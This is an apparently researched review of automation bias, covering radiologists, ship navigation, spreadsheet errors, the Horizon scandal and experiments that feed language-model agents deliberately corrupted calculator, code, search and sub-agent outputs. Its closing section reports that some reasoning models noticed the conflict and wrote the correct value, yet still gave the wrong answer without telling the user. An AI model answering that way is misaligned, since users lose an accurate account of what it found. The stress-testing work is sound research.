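The clearest test of experience is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. A wrong category can lead to needless tests if it is too high or delay a cancer diagnosis if it is too low.

Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the study, shows that the display looked like a real product and included a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists could always check a suggestion against the mammogram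 itself.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Average number correct out of the 12 with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

These accuracy figures set only an upper limit on how often radiologists followed the wrong suggestions, because a reader could reject a suggestion and still choose another wrong category. Inexperienced readers followed at most 80% of the wrong suggestions, moderately experienced readers at most 75%, and very experienced readers at most 55%.

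The table also shows false distrust. At every level of experience, readers chose a different category in 18% to 20% of the cases where the suggestion was right. Inexperienced readers therefore accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions and up to 80% of the wrong ones. If most of their mistakes did come from following the suggestion, they were hardly distinguishing good advice from bad. Very experienced readers accepted 82% of the correct suggestions and at most 55% of the wrong ones, so they could clearly tell some of them apart.

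Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far readers leaned towards a suggestion that was too high. The average score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. With only 27 people in three groups, the exact size of these differences is uncertain, but their order matches the table.

Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Correct suggestions probably raised their accuracy, so the fall from 82% to 45.5% includes the loss of good advice as well as the effect of bad advice. Compared with giving no advice, giving bad advice could have done considerably less harm than that fall suggests.

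The ten correct suggestions at the start matter as well. Suppose that, after seeing them, a radiologist estimates that the next one has a 92% chance of being right, which is roughly what a standard rule gives for ten successes and no failures (11/12). Suppose also that the radiologist's own readings are right 80% of the time, and that the two make errors independently. When they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the system is

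0.92 × 0.20 / (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.74

On these illustrative numbers, deferring to the system is sensible at first. But in the next 40 cases the system was right only 70% of the time, which lowers its chance of being right in a disagreement to 37%, so a radiologist who kept deferring would be wrong in most disagreements. Unless someone revealed the correct categories, radiologists could discover the change only by taking their own disagreements with the system seriously. That is easier for those with good grounds for confidence, which may partly explain why the very experienced did better.

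### Where experience helps

Even the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to RSNA, got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Like numeracy in the calculator experiments, experience reduced acceptance of wrong outputs but did not eliminate it.

The evidence from aviation is less encouraging. The pilots in the fire test were professionals, and in later research on pilots the more experienced ones were more susceptible to omission errors. This may be because radiologists need skill to see that the suggested category for a mammogram is wrong, and that skill grows with practice, whereas almost anyone who looks at a gauge can see that it is in its red zone. Years of flying with reliable automation may do little to improve a pilot's ability to read the gauge, while giving the pilot less and less reason to look at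 it.

If this explanation is right, "expertise" covers both the ability to judge an output and the habit of examining it, and one can increase while the other decreases. No experiment described here measured both in the same people. That would require something like tracking where radiologists look before they accept a suggestion. Dratsch's team plans to use eye-tracking to study how radiologists make decisions with AI.

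### Wrong answers from chatbots

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study of physicians who used an advanced language model for diagnosis. The physicians showed significant automation bias, and the model influenced their reasoning even when it was wrong. This extends the earlier findings from single-category BI-RADS suggestions to the prose advice of chatbots, which usually give reasons for their answers. It does not show that such advice misleads doctors more than a score alone would.

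Fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than an answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but did not find it directly tested in the studies it covers. But an explanation also gives the reader more to check. If a chatbot justifies a diagnosis by a symptom that the patient does not have, a doctor can catch the error without knowing the right diagnosis. A label alone gives the doctor no reasoning to check. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could give the same wrong diagnosis to one group of doctors as a label and to another with a fluent justification, and include a third group with no advice.

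### Searching for errors in spreadsheets

The pilots, doctors and students in these experiments all had to notice the fault while doing another task. In spreadsheet inspection experiments, by contrast, researchers plant errors in a spreadsheet, tell participants to look for them and count how many they find. People who search alone still tend to miss some, and groups generally find more than individuals.

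These experiments measure how well people find errors when they are deliberately looking for them. Someone who opens the same spreadsheet to copy a total into a report may never look at the formulas behind it. The detection rate in an inspection is therefore closer to an upper limit on the rate for ordinary users than to an estimate of it.

How hard a spreadsheet error is to find depends partly on how visible it is in the cells. A sales figure with an extra zero may stand out from its neighbours. A sum that leaves out the last row gives a plausible total, so an inspector has to open the formula to see the mistake. If the author forgot to include a cost, no cell contains the mistake, and the inspector has to know what the spreadsheet should include. A careful reader could examine every cell and still miss the omission, much as Skitka's students missed events for which no message appeared.

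### From the laboratory to the ward

*Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use. The researchers also chose how often the suggestions would be wrong. If a real system is wrong less often, its users have better reason to accept each suggestion, but they also see fewer errors that might remind them to check.

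Engine fires are very rare on ordinary flights, but instructors routinely stage emergencies in simulators. A pilot who sees a fire warning in a simulator therefore has more reason than usual to think that a fire is part of the exercise. That may explain some of the shutdowns, although the pilots' own view that the message was insufficient still counts against those decisions. Participants may also check more than usual because they know researchers are watching, and less because no real patients or passengers are at risk. A laboratory experiment alone cannot show which effect is larger.

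Medical records avoid some of these problems because they show how doctors handled wrong readings for real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined ECGs from everyday primary care in one Swedish region. The software had diagnosed one of these two heart-rhythm disorders in 988 patients and was wrong in 89 (9%). Physicians left 36 of the 89 wrong diagnoses (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that reduce blood clotting and can cause bleeding.

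The Swedish figure cannot replace the experiments, however, because the records do not show what the physicians would have concluded from the traces alone. Some of the 36 might have made the same diagnosis without the software. The 40% also covers only the software's wrong diagnoses. To judge whether the physicians trusted the software too much, we would also need to know how many of its 899 correct diagnoses they rejected.

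## Accidents and audits in which wrong outputs were believed

The Swedish ECG records show how many wrong diagnoses physicians did not correct, but not how any one error came to be accepted. Accident reports and published re-analyses can show this, because investigators reconstruct what people saw, when they saw it and what they did next.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began on 9 June, about an hour after the ship left port, when the cable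 to its GPS antenna came apart.

Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. This method can't account for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea slowly pushed the ship sideways, and the error grew to 17 miles over roughly 33 hours. Throughout, the receiver displayed coordinates in the same size and format as before.

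The receiver warned the crew with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch's, and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its screen. But it stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The map display at the console did not change. The officers knew what the letters meant and had often seen them during brief losses of signal, so they may have learned to pay them little attention. All testified that they did not see the letters on this voyage.

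The autopilot also calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was itself using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound. The captain required his officers to plot the position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart showed the same wrong position as the map display.

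A second navigation system, Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. By then the gap was probably well over ten miles, and the investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The chief officer may have had a false memory, like the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire, but he also had an obvious reason to say he had checked.

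At about 18:45 he saw a radar target just where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, 15 miles away, which marked a wreck. By coincidence, a check against the outside world seemed to confirm the wrong position.

The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy, but he told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have failed to show the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water ahead, but he did not act on any of these reports. The depth alarm gave no warning because someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the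 grounding. The master had the two systems compared only after the ship ran aground, and he then realised that the GPS was at least 15 miles out.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the causes, which also included poor training and poor design. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that this analysis almost ignored basic seamanship. The objection has some merit, since reporting a buoy that one has not seen is a serious lapse on any ship. But the second officer did so because the GPS showed him on track, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

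### Two spreadsheet errors

In January 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff circulated *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) redid the calculation in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* and found average growth of 2.2%.

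One cause was a formula that averaged 15 rows of a spreadsheet instead of 20, and so left out the first five countries in the alphabet. Only one of these, Belgium, had any years in the high-debt group, with average growth of 2.6%. The published average covered seven countries, so adding Belgium as an eighth gives

(7 × (−0.1) + 2.6) / 8 ≈ 0.2

The spreadsheet error, a formula that accidentally skipped five countries, therefore explains about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two results. The rest came mainly from two decisions by Reinhart and Rogoff. They left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave every country equal weight however many years it contributed. Economists can argue about this weighting, under which a single bad year in New Zealand, with growth of −7.6%, counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom with average growth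 of 2.4%. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) wrongly attributes the figure of −0.1% to the Excel error alone.

Readers could not see the formula, but the paper also reported that median growth in the high-debt group was 1.6%. A mean so far below the median is usually the result of one or two extreme values, so readers had a reason to look at the underlying data. Few people seem to have followed this up, and the mean went uncorrected for more than three years. In LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth, and austerity*, Pollin describes how the paper supported the case for austerity, and lists Paul Ryan in the US Congress, the British chancellor George Osborne and the European Commission's Olli Rehn among the policymakers who cited it.

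The error came out because Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the result. Pollin, one of his teachers, at first told him he had to be wrong, since he was a student and the two professors were eminent. The same reasoning makes it sensible to trust a calculator over one's own arithmetic, and at the start it was probably right. But Pollin kept asking Herndon to check his work, and after about a month he was persuaded that the student had found something. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent Herndon their spreadsheet in early April 2013, and he could see the formula. They admitted the spreadsheet error but continued to defend their broader finding that high debt goes with slower growth. Pollin was still answering critics of the replication in January 2014, in his *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*.

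The error at JPMorgan Chase was in value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in twenty. In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, was exceeding its limit on this measure. It then adopted a new model that halved its value at risk, from $132 million to $66 million. Staff ran this model by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another, according to a January 2013 report by the bank's own task force.

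One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, as intended, so every change appeared half as large as it was. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, when the correct result was 10/105, or 9.5%. The task force concluded that this error had probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered the value at risk.

The old model's figure was twice as high for the same positions, which was the best evidence against the new figure. But the office had introduced the new model because it thought the old one overstated the risk, so it expected a large drop. The bank's model reviewers approved the process even though they had noticed that it relied on manual work in spreadsheets and was prone to error.

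The bank relied on the wrong figures until May 2012, when mounting losses led it to re-examine the model and return to the old one. It then restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank disclosed a trading loss of about $2 billion on 10 May. The final loss was about $6 billion. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) points out that the bank, in its report, blamed the spreadsheet for only a portion of the loss. The formula made the trades look less dangerous, and a more accurate figure might have led someone to stop them earlier.

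### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. The software calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch held less, the Post Office usually required the sub-postmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

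In many cases no money was missing. One fault, which the High Court examined in 2019, could record a cash transfer several times if the user kept pressing a key while the screen appeared to be stuck. At one branch, a transfer of £8,000 became £32,000, which left an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (Press Association, October 2026) reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, while the BBC reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly accused.

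The evidence against Horizon's figures included Fujitsu's own records of known errors and the denials of the accused, who often had shown no other sign of dishonesty. Individual sub-postmasters had no access to Fujitsu's records and depended largely on transaction data from Horizon itself to challenge a shortfall. Many also testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems, which hid the best evidence, the number of similar complaints.

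Software that handles most accounts correctly can still cause a large share of the shortfalls, though this may have seemed unlikely to the Post Office. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 branches that each produce one account a month, software that creates a large false shortfall in 1 account in 10,000 would create 12 a year. If theft also caused 12 large shortfalls a year, the software would be to blame for half of the total, even though 99.99% of all accounts were free of such errors. Investigators see only the shortfalls, so they should ask how many of those the software could have caused.

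The error lasted about twenty years and came out mainly through a lawsuit by 555 claimants led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) explains that the volume covers compensation and the human impact, which the chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, calls "disastrous". The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports his findings that at least 59 people contemplated suicide and that there is a "real possibility" that 13 took their own lives because of what happened to them. It also reports his conclusion that Post Office bosses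 should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate.

The inquiry has not yet published its remaining findings, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* described even September 2026 as an unlikely date for them. Claimants had received about £1.7 billion by the end of that month, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also announced an independent investigation of software that branches used before Horizon.

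Horizon differs from a rigged calculator in that many of the people at the terminals suspected the output, and some said so from the start. The organisation that accepted the output had the power to make them pay, and admitting the fault would have brought it large costs. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether people notice wrong results, but much stronger evidence that noticing one achieves little if the person who notices has no independent record and no authority.

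### A result that its authors doubted

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a team of physicists with a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. These came from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 km away, and arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The estimated uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was a very unlikely explanation.

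The OPERA team had looked for a mistake for months without finding one. It published the measurement without a physical interpretation and asked other scientists to scrutinise it. The main reason for doubt was relativity, which had passed every test for a century. Another was a supernova, an exploding star, observed in 1987. Its neutrinos travelled for about 168,000 years and reached the Earth within hours of its light. If they had exceeded the speed of light by the same proportion as OPERA's, about 1 part in 40,000, they would have arrived about four years early. This did not settle the matter, because the supernova's neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's.

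OPERA repeated the experiment that autumn. The original measurement had used long pulses of neutrinos, which made it hard to know when any single neutrino had left CERN, so the team asked for much shorter pulses. Twenty neutrinos from these again arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. The new test ruled out one possible mistake, but it relied on the same faulty timing equipment in Italy.

In February 2012 the team announced that it had found two problems. A fibre-optic cable that carried the GPS time signal to the detector's main clock was not properly connected, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds and made the neutrinos seem early. The clock itself ran slightly fast, which had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. A comparison with a neighbouring detector, using cosmic-ray particles that passed through both, showed that the time shift had lasted for about three years. After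 correction, the neutrinos' speed was consistent with that of light, as it was in measurements from ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory.

The loose cable gave no more warning than the Royal Majesty's broken one, and it affected the data for much longer. The physicists doubted the output because it conflicted with something they had very strong reasons to believe, much as students became suspicious of an age of 114 for a grandmother but not of 60. Doubt alone did not reveal the fault, and even a careful repetition appeared to confirm the result. But the physicists kept searching because of their doubt, and others did not treat the result as established. The physicists also had time to search, whereas the second officer had only about 45 minutes from when the buoy was due until the grounding.

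### Conditions that recur

The officers of the Royal Majesty had used a reliable GPS for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought this may have persuaded them that they did not need a second source of position. Horizon also produced ordinary accounts in most branches most of the time. But people also believed wrong outputs without a long record of reliability. JPMorgan's model was new, and policymakers who cited Reinhart and Rogoff were trusting the economists' reputation, not a tool they had used before.

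All the wrong outputs looked normal to the people who relied on them. The ship's receiver showed that it was working in a degraded mode, but not where the officers were looking. The spreadsheets and Horizon's accounts gave no sign of error, since an average taken over 15 rows, for example, looks just like one taken over 20.

The checks often depended on the faulty source. The ship's position alarm compared two estimates from the same compass and speed readings, and the hourly plot copied the GPS position. Sub-postmasters had to contest Horizon's figures with Horizon's data. JPMorgan limited its traders' value at risk, but the faulty model calculated the figure that the bank compared with the limit. OPERA's second experiment used the same cable as the first. Because the faults were persistent, a check that reused the source reproduced the error and gave people another reason to believe it.

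Information from outside the faulty system exposed most of the errors. It came from Loran-C on the ship, from a comparison with a neighbouring detector at OPERA, and from a separate calculation and then the original spreadsheet in Herndon's case. On the ship and at the bank, however, people consulted the better source only after the damage had made the error hard to ignore.

### How often this happens

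These cases cannot show how often people accept wrong outputs, because investigators and journalists chose them for the harm or attention that followed. Suppose that GPS receivers on ships lose their antenna signal 1,000 times and that crews notice in 990 cases. If the other ten ships run aground, all ten accident reports will describe a crew that missed the fault. The reports would look the same if crews had noticed only 500 failures and 490 of the other 500 ships had happened to stay in deep water.

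The Royal Majesty's history includes some of these missing successes. Its officers had often dealt with brief losses of GPS signal, when the map on the radar jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. They had learned to switch the autopilot to another mode until the signal returned. The NTSB recorded these episodes only because the ship later ran aground. The episodes suggest that the officers could manage a visible fault, even though they missed a silent one for a day and a half.

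Hindsight can also make warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows where the ship was can recognize the red lights as a warning, but lookouts report many lights in a night, and most of them mean nothing. Relying on famous cases exaggerates how long errors last, because a formula that someone corrects the same afternoon never becomes famous.

Field audits of spreadsheets avoid part of this bias, because auditors examine working files whether or not anything has gone wrong. Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, combined several such audits in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* and found errors in 88% of 113 spreadsheets. That share sounds alarming, but it does not require much carelessness. Powell, Baker and Lawson, who audited 50 spreadsheets in use at various organisations, found errors in only 0.8% to 1.8% of the cells with formulas, depending on what they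 counted as an error. If 1% of formulas are wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that a spreadsheet with 300 formulas contains at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009), Powell, Baker and Lawson examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations to find out how much each error changed the results. Many errors changed nothing, and others affected only unimportant parts of the file. By Panko's summary, 11 of the 25 spreadsheets (44%) had at least one error that altered a number. Some of those errors had effects of more than $100,000. An altered number does not necessarily lead to a bad decision, since a manager may ignore it or make the same choice with the correct figure.

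The sample is small, and organisations that let researchers inspect their files may not be typical. The audits also count only the errors that remained. If auditors find three wrong formulas in a spreadsheet, its users may have missed every error, or they may have corrected thirty others. To calculate an acceptance rate from the audits, researchers would need to know which errors users had caught and which of the remaining ones had produced a number that someone looked at.

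## Experiments that give agents wrong tool outputs

Researchers who test agents plant the errors themselves and record every step, so, unlike spreadsheet auditors, they know which errors their subjects saw. When the agent calls a tool, the tool produces a correct result, but software between the two changes the part that matters for the answer and passes the result on in the usual format. The agent may call the tool again before it answers. The researchers then compare its answer with the correct value and with the planted one.

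If an agent's answer matches the planted value, that is good evidence that the error came from the tool, because the agent is unlikely to reach the same wrong number to three decimal places by its own mistake. How often agents accept the planted value depends heavily on how wrong it is, whether the agent could have found the right answer without the tool, and whether a second call repeats the error.

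### A broken calculator in the prompt

Sun and colleagues used a simplified version of this procedure in 2024. They pasted a result into the prompt, labelled it as a calculator's output and asked the model to refer to it when answering, so the model never called a live tool. Each of the 300 equations combined three whole numbers with two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and the hardest used numbers between −1,000 and 1,000.

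The calculator returned three kinds of wrong answer. For (2 + 3) × 5, which equals 25, it might return 21 (a changed digit), 205 (an extra digit) or −25 (a flipped sign). The table shows how often five models answered correctly when the prompt included no warning that the calculator might be wrong.

| Model | Best result without a calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
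| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

Every model did worse with a broken calculator than with none. GPT-3.5 lost the most, at 62.6 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the largest drop as 47 points, which is the figure for Command-R.)

Part of this drop comes from the prompts. Most of the best results without a calculator came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and included five solved examples, while the results with the broken calculator came from a plainer prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step about the broken calculator's output, its accuracy rose from 23% to 46%, and adding solved examples raised it to 87%. But Command-R's accuracy fell to 11% when examples were added.

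Sun and colleagues asked the models only to accept or reject each result, to find out which faults they could detect. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, the models judged between 62% (Command-R) and 92% (GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5) of the results correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 scored 79%, so it could often recognise a wrong result even though it usually repeated one when asked for the answer.

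The numerical size of an error barely predicted whether models rejected it. The number of characters that differed from the correct result was a much better predictor. By this measure, 119 is further from 123 than −123 is, because it changes two characters instead of one. Sun and colleagues connect this finding to research suggesting that language models memorise strings of digits rather than reason about quantities.

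That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were best at spotting flipped signs, and a flipped sign changes only one character. GPT-3.5 and Command-R were best at spotting extra or missing digits, and Command-R+ was best at spotting a wrong last digit. All five models rejected far fewer errors when the correct answer was above a million.

Models also detected more wrong results for equations they could solve. But the larger models rejected most wrong results even for equations they had failed to solve, which makes sense if they checked whether results were plausible.

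Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of three of the five models on this task. Most mistakes made with such reasoning were cases of false distrust, in which the model miscopied part of the equation, got a different answer and rejected a correct result.

False distrust was also a problem in a test with naturally occurring faults. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judged an object detector's output in a simulated household robot and had to reject it only if a mistake affected the robot's task. They did better when the detector had made many mistakes, but they also rejected many outputs with harmless mistakes or none.

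### Fourteen models with a faulty code executor

Yang and colleagues tested live tool use two years later. Their agents wrote Python code to solve 300 arithmetic problems, and the code executor altered every number that the code printed. If *o* is the correct output and *p* is the size of the error in per cent, the agent received

The formula is *s* × *o* × *r* for an upward error and *s* × *o* ÷ *r* for a downward error, where *r* = 1 + *p*/100.

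The factor *s* is 1 if the result keeps its sign and −1 if the sign flips. Suppose the correct output is 200 and *p* is 50, so *r* is 1.5. The agent sees 300, 133.333, −300 or −133.333, depending on which of the four combinations the researchers assigned to the problem. They assigned each combination to 75 problems.

In one condition *p* ranged from 1 to 100, so the largest errors doubled or halved the result. In the other it ranged from 101 to 10,000, so the largest errors multiplied or divided the result by 101. The researchers sampled *p* on a logarithmic scale, which made values near the lower end of each range more likely. About half of the smaller errors used a *p* below 10, and about half of the larger errors changed the result by a factor of more than 11.

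Each model attempted every problem three times in each condition. The table's second column shows how often the model was right without the tool, and the last column shows the displacement rate for the smaller errors.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Adoption, errors of 1–100% | Adoption, errors of 101–10,000% | Displacement, errors of 1–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
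| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.1% | 19.2% | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 77.0% | 21.0% | 6.6% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.3% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 37.9% | 20.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 87.6% | 39.4% | 30.9% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 37.6% | 42.8% |
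| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.2% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 52.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
| Average | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

The average displacement rate is nearly as high as the adoption rate, so an inability to do the arithmetic does not explain most of the acceptance. Skill at arithmetic also did not predict which models resisted the errors. GPT-5.4-nano accepted 60.4% of the smaller errors and Muse Glimmer-30B accepted 4.9%, though each solved about 93% of the problems without the tool.

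Making the errors larger helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted almost none of the larger errors, while the four GPT models still accepted 40% to 55% of them.

GPT-OSS-120B accepted slightly more errors than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, so larger models were not always more resistant. The reasoning versions of the two Qwen models, which write out their thinking before they answer, accepted smaller errors less often than the standard versions did, by 13 and 19 percentage points. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did not have this advantage with larger errors.

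These rates slightly understate how often agents accepted a wrong result they had seen, because the denominators include runs in which the agent never received one. In separate runs with a working executor, GPT-OSS-20B solved 52 of 300 problems without receiving a result from the tool.

### Operations and signs

The average hides large differences between types of problem. The next table combines all 14 models and covers the smaller errors.

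| Operation | Adoption | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Remainder after division | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Division | 36.6% | 36.4% |
| Multiplication | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Powers | 48.0% | 43.8% |
| Logarithms | 57.1% | 57.7% |

Agents accepted 56.3% of the wrong results that had the correct sign and 14.7% of those with a flipped sign. The rates were similar, at 50.9% and 15.5%, even on problems the agents could solve without the tool.

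Gemma-4-31B's results suggest how such a pattern can arise. It never accepted a wrong sum, a wrong remainder or any result with a flipped sign, but it accepted 48% of the wrong powers. About half of the wrong powers had a flipped sign, so it must have accepted more than 90% of those with the correct sign. For powers that it could work out without the tool, its overall acceptance rate was only 30%. It seems to have rejected results that broke a rule about signs or that it could recalculate, and accepted most of the rest.

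GPT-OSS-120B accepted every wrong logarithm in the smaller-error condition, even those with a flipped sign. In one problem, the correct answer was the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is about 7.05 because 2.5 must be raised to about that power to give 637.1. A negative answer had to be wrong, since every negative power of 2.5 is below 1. The model solved 89% of the arithmetic problems without the tool, so it probably had the knowledge to reject such results.

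Agents accepted wrong results less often in word problems than in bare arithmetic. In a further test with 871 word problems, seven models accepted an average of 21.5% of the wrong results, even though none of those results had a flipped sign. GPT-5.4-nano accepted 27.8%, compared with 77.1% of the wrong results that had the correct sign in the bare arithmetic problems. A story may give an agent more to check a number against, but the two sets of problems also require different calculations, which could explain the difference instead.

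### Search results and reports from other models

The same paper tested web search with 418 factual questions. The researchers rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Agents accepted plausible wrong answers in 68.0% of cases, and invented names or absurd numbers in 36.9%. They accepted answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6% of cases.

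Accepting a plausible search result is often reasonable, especially in this experiment, because the rewritten results left out the correct answer and another search could not easily reveal the fault. Giving up a correct answer to a question whose answer never changes is harder to defend, but agents did so in 53.9% of cases. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after receiving the altered results.

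An extra test, on search only, covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models accepted between 49% and 59% of the plausible wrong answers and had displacement rates between 33% and 40%. Each model answered 90 questions once, so the differences between them mean little. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 5's displacement rate, for example, is 14% to 55%.

Agents can also delegate work to a sub-agent, a second language model that does part of the task and reports back. Yang and colleagues replaced one main claim in a sub-agent's summary of a paper or novel with a false one, and the agents repeated 40.1% of these claims. The rate was 24.0% for papers published before the models' training data ended and 55.4% for later papers, which suggests that agents used their own knowledge where they had any.

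In another test, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report, and accepted the planted answer 94.7% of the time. The displacement rate was 91.9%, but the agents had scored only 40% without the report on questions with four options, so many of their original correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

When tasks needed both a fact and a calculation, and both tools were faulty, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

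### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Yang and colleagues had another language model examine the reasoning of six models in runs where they had accepted one of the smaller errors, to find out whether they had noticed it. The clearest evidence comes from the two Qwen reasoning models, because their full reasoning is available.

Qwen3-30B accepted a wrong result from the code executor in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of these (88%) and contained the correct value in 259 (73%). Qwen3-235B accepted a wrong result in 173 runs, and its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 166 (96%) and contained the correct value in 111 (64%). Qwen3-30B never warned the user in its final answer, and Qwen3-235B did so in 12 runs.

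The count of conflicts is on the high side because it includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The count of correct values is stronger evidence. In most of these runs, the model had written down the right answer before it gave the wrong one, so better arithmetic would not have helped.

It is unclear how far this applies to other models. The developer of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano releases only summaries of their reasoning. These included a mention of a conflict in 4% and 14% of runs, respectively, and the correct value in under 1%, but the summaries may leave out such doubts. For the two Gemini models, only eight of the runs with the code executor had a readable summary.

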